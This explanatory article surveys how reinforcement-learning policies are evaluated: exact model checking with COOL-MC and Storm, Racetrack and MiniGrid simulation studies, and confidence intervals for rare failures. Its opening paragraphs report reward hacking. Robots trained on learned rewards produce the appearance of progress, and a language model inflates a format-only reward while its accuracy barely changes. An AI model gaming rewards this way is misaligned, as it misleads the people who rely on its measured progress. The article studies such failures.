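Some recent robot training replaces hand-written bonuses with a neural network that watches the robot and estimates its progress. This makes the reward dense, but the policy can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success perceived by such networks with true success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward, training mostly failed because the robot found behaviour that looked like progress without completing the task. These models repeatedly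 gave moderate scores to a robot that was merely close to an object or aligned with it. The paper's own model usually recognised failures, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from, which brings back the problem of sparse rewards.

Language models trained with rewards have the same problem. In an experiment on questions about charts, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model only for the format of its answers. The training reward rose to 4.7 times its initial level, which on its own would have suggested great progress, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial level.

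A success rate would have exposed the failures in these cases, but it can miss others. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task in which the robot could open a distractor instead of the target. When the rewards came from learned visual models, successes and wrong-object failures both rose, while other outcomes became less common. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose at least as much, but wrong-object failures did not rise. In one comparison, policies trained on a learned reward ended with a wrong-object failure rate 9.2 percentage points higher than policies trained on task completion.

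An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have approved of both kinds of training. Even the rate of wrong-object failures is incomplete, because it omits episodes in which the robot opens the distractor but still completes the task. Those episodes also became more common under the learned rewards. If opening the distractor counts as unsafe, these episodes add to the violation probability, and a goal probability with the "until" condition excludes those in which the robot opened the distractor before completing the task.

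## Exact model checking of trained policies

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool of the same name that connects neural-network policies to the model checker Storm. Dennis Gross, who has since written or co-written most of the exact model-checking studies, is a different researcher from the Gros of the Racetrack experiments.

### How the tool builds the chain

Given an MDP, a trained network and a property to check, the tool does the following:

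1. It passes the initial state to the network, which outputs an action.
2. It looks up which states this action can lead to, and with what probabilities, and adds these transitions to the chain.
3. It repeats this for every newly added state, except those where the property is already settled, such as a crash.
4. When no new states remain, it passes the chain to Storm, which solves the equations for the probability.

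Storm analyzes only the finished chain, so the network can have any size or internal structure. The policy must choose from a finite list of actions using only the current state. If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order (Gross 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). Gros and colleagues count such a choice as a failure, so the two approaches can give different goal probabilities for the same network.

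The chain can be far smaller than the MDP because each state keeps the transitions of only one action, and the chain omits states that only other actions lead to. How much this saves depends on the task. The 2022 paper includes a taxi that carries two passengers on limited fuel and an agent that dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. Three later *COOL-MC* papers by Gross (2026) cover a blood bank's platelet orders, the upkeep of three bridges, and intensive care for sepsis (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*).

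| Task | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

Under the trained platelet policy, more than 99% of the possible stock levels and ages never occur. In the obstacle task, by contrast, the policy's Markov chain has one state for every placement of the agent and the two obstacles on 100 cells, or one million states. Because the policy picks one of four actions in each state, the chain still has about three quarters fewer transitions than the full MDP. This reduction let Storm check the chain, although it ran out of memory on the full MDP. Building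 the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had about three million states and the check failed.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random. The original COOL-MC checked such a policy as if it always took its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action with a probability above zero. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

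P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′)

For example, an action that the policy picks with probability 0.3 and that leads to s′ with probability 0.2 contributes 0.06.

They tested this on simplified versions of two Atari games and on a small obstacle grid. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, and in Crazy Climber a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The times include building and checking the chain:

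| Event | Likeliest action: states | Time | Result | All actions: states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 123 | 2.5 s | 0.7 | 496 | 11 s | 0.7 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 21 | 0.5 s | 1.0 | 272 | 6 s | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 8,192 | 146 s | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 1.0 |
| Obstacles: collides within 100 steps | 625 | 1.5 s | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.84 |

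In all four cases, the chain with all actions has as many states as the full MDP but 28% to 42% fewer transitions. Storm built and checked the full MDPs in two seconds or less, presumably because it did not have to query a network in every state. For policies that choose actions at random, the chain may therefore save little memory and take a long time to build.

Three of the four results do not depend on the method, but the collision probability in Crazy Climber changes from 0 to 1. This change may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the property has no step limit, so even a tiny chance of a fatal move in each step makes a collision certain in the long run. The trained policy averaged about 76 points, one for each level climbed, so it evidently survived for a while. A step-bounded probability would distinguish it from a policy that collides with the first falling object. Which of the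 two chains is right depends on whether the user will switch the randomness off.

### Returns and exact probabilities for the same policy

None of these studies set out to compare rankings, but several report a return from training as well as an exact probability. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add another taxi and a cleaning robot. The table lists every policy for which these papers give both numbers:

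| Task | Source | Mean return | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | 0.56 | falls into water: 0.18 |
| Taxi | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | −1,220.49 | finishes both jobs: 1 |
| Smart grid | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | −1,000 | blackout within 1,000 steps: 0.02 |
| Stock market | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | 371.07 | bankruptcy: 0 |
| James Bond | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | 13.43 | game ends within 15 steps: 0.23 |
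| Crazy Climber | Gross and colleagues, 2022 | 6 | game ends within 15 steps: 0 |
| Freeway | Gross and Spieker, 2024 | 0.78 | crosses the road: 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber | Gross and Spieker, 2024 | 76.22 | ever collides: 1 |
| Obstacles | Gross and Spieker, 2024 | 6,194 | collides within 100 steps: 0.84 |
| Taxi | Gross and Spieker, 2025 | −615 | finishes both jobs: 1 |
| Cleaning robot | Gross and Spieker, 2025 | 67.8 | runs out of energy: 0.6 |
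| Platelet orders | Gross, 2026 | −47.13 | stock runs out within 200 steps: 0.029 |
| Sepsis treatment | Gross, 2026 | 0.8751 | patient survives: 0.8751 |

The sepsis return is the undiscounted one, which equals the survival probability because the only reward is 1 for survival.

These thirteen policies are too few, and spread over too many tasks, to show whether the two measures rank policies the same way. Comparing rankings requires at least two policies for the same task, and only the taxi and Crazy Climber tasks appear twice. Both taxi policies are certain to finish their jobs, so goal probability ranks them equal, but the return of one is about twice as good. Almost every step loses at least 21 points, so the difference mostly reflects shorter trips. The probabilities for the two Crazy Climber policies aren't comparable, because one covers 15 steps and the other has no step limit. So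 although the policy with the higher return is certain to collide, this doesn't show that the measures rank the two differently. The 2022 paper also includes a second trained taxi policy, with a return of −1,472.55, but shows its probabilities only as curves.

The returns are also a poor match for the probabilities beside them. Gross and colleagues report the best average return over 100 successive training episodes, when the agent still took at least 10% of its actions at random. They model-checked the finished network without that randomness. On Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the undiscounted return should equal the goal probability. The reported return is 0.56, but the exact result implies a goal probability of about 0.82. The smart-grid return of −1,000 is exactly the penalty for one blackout, which suggests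 that nearly every training episode ended in one, but the finished policy has a 2% chance of a blackout in 1,000 steps. In Freeway, where the return should also equal the goal probability, the gap is only 0.08, which chance could explain because an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05 there.

Single rows still show information that a return can leave out. For example, the cleaning robot's average return of 67.8 doesn't reveal that it runs out of energy in 60% of episodes.

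In the platelet study, the probability leaves out more than the return does. The policy loses 5 points for each unit of unmet demand and 1 for each unit that expires. If −47.13 is the total for a 200-step (100-day) episode, the average episode has about 9 units of unmet demand, 47 expired units, or some mixture. The 2.9% covers only states with nothing in stock. In the model, the previous order arrives in the same transition that removes the day's demand, so a day when some patients get no platelets isn't counted if a delivery is due.

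### The best any policy could do

Comparing a trained policy with the best value that Storm finds on the full MDP helps to tell a bad policy from a hard task. The Frozen Lake policy fails in 18% of episodes, but Gross computed a best achievable goal probability of 0.822, so the policy is about as good as possible and its failures are due to the ice. The bridge policy fails in only 3.55% of episodes, but all of these failures are avoidable, because some maintenance policy keeps all three bridges standing for the full 20 years within the budget. The Freeway policy also falls short of the optimum, since it gets the chicken across in 70% of episodes and 100% is possible.

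*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm can also compute such values for each decision. Let V(s) be the best goal probability from state s, and Q(s, a) the goal probability after taking action a there and acting optimally from then on. The loss from that decision is V(s) − Q(s, a). If every episode ends at the goal or in a dead end, the average sum of these losses over an episode equals the gap between the best goal probability and the policy's own. For the toy car, V on the road is 0.98 and Q for *fast* is 0.9, so 8 percentage points of the fast car's 10% crash rate come from the choice and 2 are unavoidable. A car that always waits never arrives, but each wait has zero loss because the car can still drive slowly afterwards.

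This is one reason counting good decisions does not work as a score. Gross had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and measured how often each network made a good decision. One taxi network made good decisions in 98.4% of states but met its safety requirement with probability 0. Others made good decisions in only 39% of states but finished their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that never affected the outcome.

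*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts states by the lowest risk any policy could achieve from them. In a critical state some actions exceed the user's risk limit, and in a dangerous state all of them do. When a policy crashes from a dangerous state, its last action may have been the best available, so the evaluator should look for the mistake earlier in the episode.

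The best achievable violation probability can be an unfair standard. On Frozen Lake it is 0, because an agent that always steers towards the upper edge stays in the top row, where there are no holes, and never reaches the goal. For a blood bank, Gross reports a minimum probability of 0 for having a full store, but a policy that never orders anything achieves this, so it is a poor standard for judging the trained policy's 1.05%. The minimum probability of running out of stock is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a policy that achieves one minimum need not achieve the other. Comparing goal probabilities avoids this problem.

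The worst achievable value also helps in judging a policy. In the sepsis model, the survival probability ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best, so a policy that achieves 0.75 is less than halfway from the worst to the best. The trained policy reached the maximum, but Gross had first trained it to copy the optimal policy that Storm computed, and during further training a filter replaced every suboptimal action.

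### What the result depends on

The computed probability is only as accurate as the numbers in the model. If *slow* crashes the toy car with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01 and reaches the goal with 0.48 instead of 0.49, the violation probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The sepsis model takes its transition probabilities from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012. When probabilities are estimated from data, even exact model checking gives only an estimate of the true value, as the error analysis in *RECREG* (2026) makes explicit. Many of the bridges' deterioration rates are invented, and Gross advises caution about the absolute figures.

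Models also leave things out. The Freeway model has fewer pixels than the original game and keeps the chicken in the middle column. The bridge model stops after 20 years, so neither the return nor the failure probability includes a collapse in year 21. The policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of this period. When Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754.

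Comparing a trained policy with the best possible policy requires the full MDP, so the size of the task limits this comparison more than it limits checking the trained policy alone. For a larger task, an evaluator may be able to compute a policy's failure rate but not how much of it was avoidable.

A policy that is perfect on one task may fail on a slightly different one. Six of the taxi networks in Gross's study of written weights complete two jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third job and changed nothing else, four of the six completed all three jobs with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two-job model ends at the second drop-off, so it contains none of the states in which those two networks fail.

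## Simulation experiments on Racetrack and MiniGrid

The exact model-checking studies report too few policies per task to compare rankings by return with rankings by probability. A group at Saarland University came closer to a direct comparison by training many policies on the same Racetrack and MiniGrid maps and estimating their returns and goal probabilities by simulation.

The Saarland experiments contain clear local weaknesses and a clear gap between accuracy and success, but no rank reversal between overall return and overall goal probability. These three patterns are easy to confuse. A local weakness can be hidden within a single measure, because an average over all starting cells can conceal a few from which the policy usually fails. A gap between accuracy and success occurs when a policy picks the best action more often than its rival but fails on more trips. In a rank reversal, one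 policy has the higher overall return and another has the higher overall goal probability, as with the fast and careful cars.

### A crash probability for every starting cell

In 2022, Gros and colleagues trained networks for three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return that follows each action. The policy then takes the action with the highest predicted return. Each network received 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions.

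For each map, the team examined the network with the highest return. They placed the car at rest in each cell and simulated enough episodes to estimate the crash probability from there to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Colouring each cell by its estimate gives a heat map. The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on a map with 500 free cells up to about 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01.

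The differences between regions were much larger. On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, though higher in the left turn before the goal. It was above 0.5 on large parts of Barto-big and Ring. Crashes were generally more likely farther from the goal.

A car can crash this often and still get a higher return than a parked one, because with a crash penalty of 50 the break-even success probability is one third. This is not a rank reversal, which would require a second network that crashes less but has a lower return.

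Slower driving could probably have prevented many of the crashes, at least where the track leaves enough room. The car's attempts to accelerate or brake failed 20% of the time, but if it moves one cell per step and starts braking five cells before a wall, it hits the wall only if five attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Some of the crashes may still have been unavoidable because of these failures.

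The team separated avoidable from unavoidable failures in a stress test on Barto-big. They ran a network trained at 20% noise (the probability that an action fails) at 50% noise, and used an exact model checker to compute the best possible probability of reaching the goal at that noise level. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell clearly short elsewhere. Even the optimal policy did not always reach the goal.

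The comparison disadvantages the network, because the optimal policy was computed for the more slippery road and the network was never trained on it. For *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the group later trained policies at 50% noise on this map and one other, and at 10% on a third. The paper describes most of its deep Q-learning policies as near-optimal, so the change in road conditions probably explains much of the network's poor result.

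### More training and different starting points

On Barto-big, the average return during training rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes, when it reached its maximum. The overall goal probability rose too. But in an area near the start of the map, the goal probability dropped below 0.25.

For example, suppose the goal probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in 5% of the cells and rises from 0.8 to 0.84 in the rest. The average rises to 0.808, but the earlier network would be the better choice if most trips began in the cells where the probability fell.

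Average goal probability and return both favored the same network. Breaking down either measure by starting cell would have revealed the problem, but switching from one measure to the other would not. A car that succeeds on fewer than a quarter of its trips has an undiscounted return below 25, compared with 100 for one that always succeeds, so the area would also stand out on a heat map of returns.

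Gros and colleagues found further local differences when they selected networks with similar training returns and measured how long the simulations took. Some of these networks still drove badly in places where others did well, such as the last curve.

The starting points used in training also matter. On the Ring map, the team compared a network that began every training episode on the start line with one that began on random cells. The first happened to find the goal by the bottom route, kept using it, and never learned to drive in the top part of the map. The second learned to drive across much more of the map. Whether this counts as a failure of the first network depends on the task, since a car that always begins on the start line may never need the top part.

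The learning curves could not show which of the two networks was better, because random starts are often close to the goal and discounting then reduces the reward less. With the usual rewards and γ = 0.99, a car that starts 10 steps from the goal and crashes in step 10 on 15% of its trips has an expected return of 70.8, while a car that starts 40 steps away and never crashes has an expected return of only 67.6.

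### Training on the weak regions

Training can concentrate on weak regions found with heat maps. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the group paused training every 10,000 episodes to estimate the policy's performance from each region of the map. One version of the method then started more episodes in weak regions, while the other more often reused stored experience from episodes that had begun there.

In the first version, with equally likely regions, the chance of starting in a region is proportional to 1 − E + 0.2, where E is the policy's performance there on a scale from 0 to 1. A region with a goal probability of 0.25 therefore has weight 0.95, and one with a goal probability of 0.95 has weight 0.25, so training starts in the first region 3.8 times as often as in the second. The constant 0.2 ensures that training still includes regions where the policy already performs well, so that its performance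 there does not decline.

The Racetrack maps were Barto-big and two new ones, Maze and River. The new maps contain dead-end streets, where the car has to move away from the goal before approaching it. The team marked these and some other difficult areas as hard regions and averaged their results separately.

The clearest case of a weakness hidden by averages was on Maze with duelling networks, a variant of deep Q-learning that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Policies trained with and without evaluation stages had about the same average return and goal probability over the whole map, but in the hard regions both measures were clearly higher for the policies trained with evaluation stages.

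Because the averages are equal, the gain in the hard regions must be offset by a loss elsewhere. If hard regions make up 10% of the map and the goal probability there rises by 0.2, it must fall by about 0.02 on average in the other 90%. A loss that small is difficult to see on a heat map, and many users would accept it.

With ordinary deep Q-learning, evaluation stages reduced the variance of the return between cells by up to about 40% and slightly raised the average return. The team also tried an actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. On Maze, this produced a policy that drove perfectly near the goal line but never reached the goal from most of the map. A policy that drives poorly everywhere could have the same low average return.

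The MiniGrid experiments used a grid with six randomly moving obstacles. An episode was lost if the agent walked into an obstacle or a wall. The hard regions were the narrow passages and the cells farthest from the goal. With duelling networks, starting more training episodes in regions where the policy was weak gave a slightly lower goal probability over the whole grid than ordinary training, but a higher one in the hard regions. Even when both policies are judged by goal probability, their ranking therefore depends on how much weight each starting cell gets.

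Heat maps are useful for finding regions where a policy performs poorly, but less useful for comparing policies overall. One MiniGrid policy looked slightly worse than another on the heat map of returns, but its calculated average return was slightly higher.

### Restarting from states with room for improvement

Evaluation stages require many possible starting states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) adapted them to tasks that always begin in the same few cells. Their method, RARE, saves useful states during training, evaluates the policy from each of them, and concentrates training on the states where it can improve most. They compared RARE with ordinary deep Q-learning and with Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states and explores from there.

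On one Racetrack map, the probability of reaching the goal from the start line was 0.74 with RARE, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.5 with deep Q-learning. These gaps are much larger than the estimation error of 0.01, but that error comes only from simulating the finished policies and does not include random variation in training.

RARE estimates the room for improvement by comparing the policy's current performance from a state with the best performance seen so far from similar states. Suppose the goal probability is 0.40 in a narrow alley, where the best so far is 0.45, and 0.70 on an open stretch, where the best so far is 0.95. The estimated room for improvement is then 0.05 in the alley and 0.25 on the open stretch. A method based only on failure rates would concentrate on the alley, where little improvement is possible.

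The team tested this on a map with such an alley. Training spent too much time in the alley without the estimate, and both the average return and the goal probability were higher with it.

### Better choices and more failures

The accuracy gap comes from the group's 2020 comparison of reinforcement learning with imitation learning. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert, which here was A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest route to the goal. Passive imitation trains the network on a fixed collection of states labelled with the expert's actions. DAgger, an active form of imitation, uses the partly trained network to drive, labels each state reached with the expert's action, and trains the network again on the larger collection. The reinforcement learning method was again deep Q-learning.

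Gros and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 episodes per setting, each limited to 1,000 steps. In each episode, all policies began in the same state. When the car started on the start line and the road was dry, so that no action failed, every policy reached the goal every time. When actions failed with probability 0.1, the reinforcement learning policy reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as the DAgger policy, which must therefore have succeeded in less than two thirds of episodes. Reinforcement learning also had the highest success rate when starting positions and speeds were random, and DAgger did better than passive imitation.

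The reinforcement learning policy had both the highest success rate and the highest average return. On successful trips, however, it took more steps than any other policy, including simple linear policies that often failed.

Part of this difference may come from counting only successful trips. A weak policy that starts in random places succeeds mostly from cells near the goal, so its average successful trip is short. Comparing only the episodes in which both policies succeed would remove this effect. But the effect cannot explain the whole difference, because on the dry road from the start line, where every policy succeeded, the reinforcement learning policy's path in the published example differed most from the shortest route.

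The team also judged individual actions on the dry road. They called an action optimal if it belonged to a shortest route, fatal if it made a crash unavoidable, and secure otherwise. Passive imitation networks chose optimal actions most often, especially from random positions. DAgger and reinforcement learning chose secure and fatal actions more often, but failed on fewer trips.

Gros and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning and DAgger policies crash less, despite choosing more fatal actions, because they avoid the states in which they would make fatal choices. Suppose one policy makes a fatal choice in 1% of risky states and passes through 40 of them on each trip. It succeeds with probability 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. Another policy makes a fatal choice in 5% of risky states but passes through only two, so it succeeds with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

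The expert scores actions against the shortest route, which adds to the problem. Gros (2021) explains in *Tracking the Race* that the fastest routes pass very close to walls, which works only if the policy makes no mistakes. A slippery road also makes these routes risky, because braking can fail. If a car brakes as late as possible before each of five corners, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1, it gets through all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If it brakes early enough to have a second attempt at each corner, the probability is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. The expert still rates braking early as only secure.

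The comparison between training methods was slightly uneven. The team chose the best of 120 networks for passive imitation and for DAgger, but the best of only eight for reinforcement learning, which favours the two imitation methods. However, reinforcement learning had 100,000 whole episodes, while passive imitation learned from about 100,000 labelled states and DAgger from about twice as many. This greater experience may partly explain reinforcement learning's advantage. The accuracy gap does not depend on which training method is better, because it concerns only how the finished policies behaved.

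### Why the overall rankings agreed

In most of the comparisons, overall return and overall goal probability moved in the same direction:

| Comparison | Overall return | Overall goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barto-big: 90,000 training episodes instead of 70,000 | slightly higher | higher |
| Racetrack: reinforcement learning instead of imitation | higher | higher |
| Maze, duelling networks: with evaluation stages | about equal | about equal |
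| Maze and River, deep Q-learning: with evaluation stages | slightly higher | higher |
| MiniGrid, deep Q-learning: with evaluation stages | higher | higher |
| Maze and Hansen-bigger (a larger map): RARE instead of earlier methods | higher | higher |

Only the first two rows compare the same policies by both measures. In the other four, the team used the new methods to train separate policies for each measure. The returns come from policies trained using estimates of the return, and the goal probabilities come from policies trained using estimates of goal probability. These rows therefore show that a training method improved both measures, but not that both measures rank the same policies alike.

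Still, the agreement is to be expected when success rates differ widely. In the RARE experiments, the penalty for a crash was 20 points. If every episode ends at the goal or in a crash, and all trips take equally long, goal probabilities of 0.74 and 0.65 correspond to undiscounted returns of 68.8 and 58. At γ = 0.99, the more reliable car would have to take about 17 steps longer per trip before its expected return fell to the other car's. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and a crash penalty of 50, it would have to take about 75 steps longer.

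Reversals are much more likely between policies with nearly equal success rates, where a difference of one or two steps can decide the order. Such pairs are common when a team chooses among several well-trained networks. The Saarland experiments provide little evidence about them, because they mostly compare training methods with larger differences in success rate. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports that return and goal probability are correlated across starting cells within a single policy, but that return is less sensitive to crashes.

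### Small maps and selected runs

All of these environments are small and simple. Racetrack has only one car, and the agent knows its exact position and speed. The three main maps in the RARE experiments have at most about 100,000 to 300,000 states each. The MiniGrid task in that study has about 30 billion states, mostly because the moving obstacles can be placed in many ways.

Covering every starting cell takes a lot of computing time even at this scale. In 2022, Gros and colleagues repeated their analysis on finer versions of Barto-big, which divided each original cell into as many as 25. The number of episodes needed per cell barely increased, but there were more cells and each episode took longer. The experiments on computing time used 158,377 hours of processing, or about 18 years.

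In the Racetrack heat maps, the car also starts each episode at rest. The policy can then choose to speed up, but the maps do not show what would happen if the car entered a cell at a high speed that the policy had not chosen. The 2020 comparison did include random starting speeds.

For larger tasks, the evaluation stages use one representative state per region. This loses nothing on Racetrack, where each region is one cell at zero velocity and so contains only one starting state. In MiniGrid, a region includes every direction the figure can face and every placement of the obstacles, so a single state may not be typical of its region. On a grid with 50 free cells, for example, six obstacles can be placed in about 14 million ways once the figure's position is fixed.

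For the evaluation stages, the group trained several times and reported the best result, which can make a method look better than it usually is. If goal probabilities are normally distributed across training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five runs is on average about 0.06 above the mean. This selection can also distort comparisons, since a less consistent method gains more from it.

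The RARE averages include only policies that reached the goal at all. If a method never reaches the goal in four of ten runs and achieves a goal probability of 0.7 in the other six, its reported average is 0.7, while the average over all ten is 0.42. The group marks methods that never found the goal in any run as failed. In the MiniGrid task, this happened to ordinary deep Q-learning but not to Go-Explore or RARE.

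The group designed Maze and River to highlight local weaknesses, so these maps cannot show how common such weaknesses are. On Barto-big, an older and simpler map, evaluation stages did not improve the average goal probability of deep Q-learning. The 2022 results are more convincing about how common weak regions are, because the group found them on Barto-big and Ring, which other researchers had designed. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* provides the networks, training scripts and log files from the original experiments, so others can repeat the estimates.

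*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that deep statistical model checking needs an executable model of the task. To produce a heat map, the evaluator must also be able to start the system in any chosen state as often as necessary. That is easy in a simulator, but with a real car it would mean making thousands of trips from every point on the track and accepting the crashes.

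## How many episodes it takes to measure a rare failure

Most of the Saarland estimates were accurate to within 0.01. That accuracy is enough to find cells from which a car crashes half the time, but not to tell a crash rate of 0.001 from one of 0.005. Rarer failures take more episodes to measure. Finding out that a policy can fail takes far fewer episodes than measuring how often it fails.

### What a confidence interval promises

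The coverage of a method for computing confidence intervals is the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true value. For 95% intervals, coverage should be at least 95%. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage reaches the promised level whatever the true value is. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?* that many common methods reach that level only on average over all possible probabilities, so they can fall well short at the low failure rates that matter for safety.

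The textbook interval for a probability uses the normal approximation. If p̂ is the observed failure rate in n episodes, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

This treats the error of the estimate as bell-shaped, which is reasonable if the sample contains many failures and many successes. Suppose a policy fails in one episode out of 1,000 and an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, none of them fails, so p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Almost every other outcome gives an interval that contains the true rate, so the coverage is about 63% instead of 95%. The same happens when the failure rate is near 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) warn in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the usual textbook rules for when this interval is safe to use are unreliable.

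For example, Gros and colleagues report a normal interval of [0.0, 0.0] for the collision probability of the MiniGrid agent that rarely collides. Their tool accepted 1,000 episodes as sufficient because they had asked only for an error of at most 0.025. But even if none of those episodes contained a collision, the true rate could still have been around 0.3%.

Running episodes until the interval looks narrow enough is also risky. A sample that happens to contain few failures gives a narrow interval, so the evaluator tends to stop when the estimate is too low. Budde and colleagues tested this stopping rule on expected rewards in 44 benchmark problems. In 16 of them, the intervals contained the true value significantly less often than the intended 95% of the time, and in the worst case only 72% of the time. Ten of the eleven tools they surveyed can estimate a probability to a requested precision,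 but only two of those used a sound method by default.

### No failures in n episodes

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and contains every failure rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate at which the probability of seeing this many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing this many or more is 2.5%. The method assumes that the episodes are independent, that each has the same failure probability, and that the evaluator fixed the number of episodes in advance. Under these conditions, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true failure rate, whatever that rate is.

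With 10 failures in 10,000 episodes, the estimate is 0.001 and the interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The upper end is farther from the estimate than the lower end, whereas the normal interval is symmetric.

If there are no failures, only the upper end is of interest, and the evaluator can use the whole 5% for it. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

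p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A spotless record over 300 episodes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails in less than about 1% of episodes. Showing that it fails in less than 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in the 2,995 episodes raises the upper limit to about 0.0016, and the evaluator needs roughly 4,740 episodes with one failure to get back to 0.001.

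*What Are the Odds?* also recommends a corrected version of the Wilson score interval, another classic method, and lists it as sound. In later work with Budde, the same three researchers report that the corrected interval's coverage can be slightly too low for probabilities near 0 or 1. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice for rare failures.

### Absolute and relative error

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes in advance, without any knowledge of the failure rate. For outcomes that always lie between a and b, an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

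n ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a yes-or-no outcome, b − a = 1, so Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 episodes for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper-Pearson requires at most 9,701 for the same precision. It requires the most episodes when the probability is one half. For a given number of episodes, the Clopper-Pearson interval is much narrower when the probability is near 0 or 1, while the width of Hoeffding's interval doesn't depend on the probability.

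An absolute error of 0.01 says little about a failure rate of 0.001, which it could not distinguish from 0 or from 0.01. A 10% relative error, here an absolute error of 0.0001, is more informative. By the normal approximation, this takes

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (0.1² × p) ≈ 384,000 episodes

The approximation is acceptable here because a sample of that size contains about 384 failures. The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of failures. An evaluator needs about 384 failures for a relative error of 10% and about 96 for 20%, however rare they are. Hoeffding's bound would require 184 million episodes.

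The calculation uses p, which the evaluator is trying to find. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that extending Hoeffding's rule to relative errors would require a lower bound on the unknown probability. To get around this, the evaluator can allocate part of the permitted 5% chance of error to a rough first interval, then use that interval to choose the size of a second sample.

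Another is to decide after each episode whether to continue, with a method built for that purpose. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008) developed one in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. It starts from a bound that uses the observed standard deviation σ̂ as well as the range R = b − a:

error ≤ σ̂ × √(2 ln(3/δ) ÷ n) + 3R × ln(3/δ) ÷ n

When failures are rare, outcomes vary little, so the bound's first term is small. The second term depends on the range of outcomes but shrinks faster as n grows. With n fixed in advance, this bound needs about 1.05 million episodes for the 10% relative error. The EBStop algorithm divides the permitted probability of error among all the times at which it might stop, so checking the results repeatedly does not push the total above the limit. This requires more episodes than fixing n in advance, and the algorithm never stops if the true mean is 0.

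In the *PyDSMC* results, EBStop took 249,000 episodes to estimate the MiniGrid agent's discounted return to a relative error of 2.5%. By the normal approximation, about 14,000 would have been enough.

### Why a mean return needs a known range

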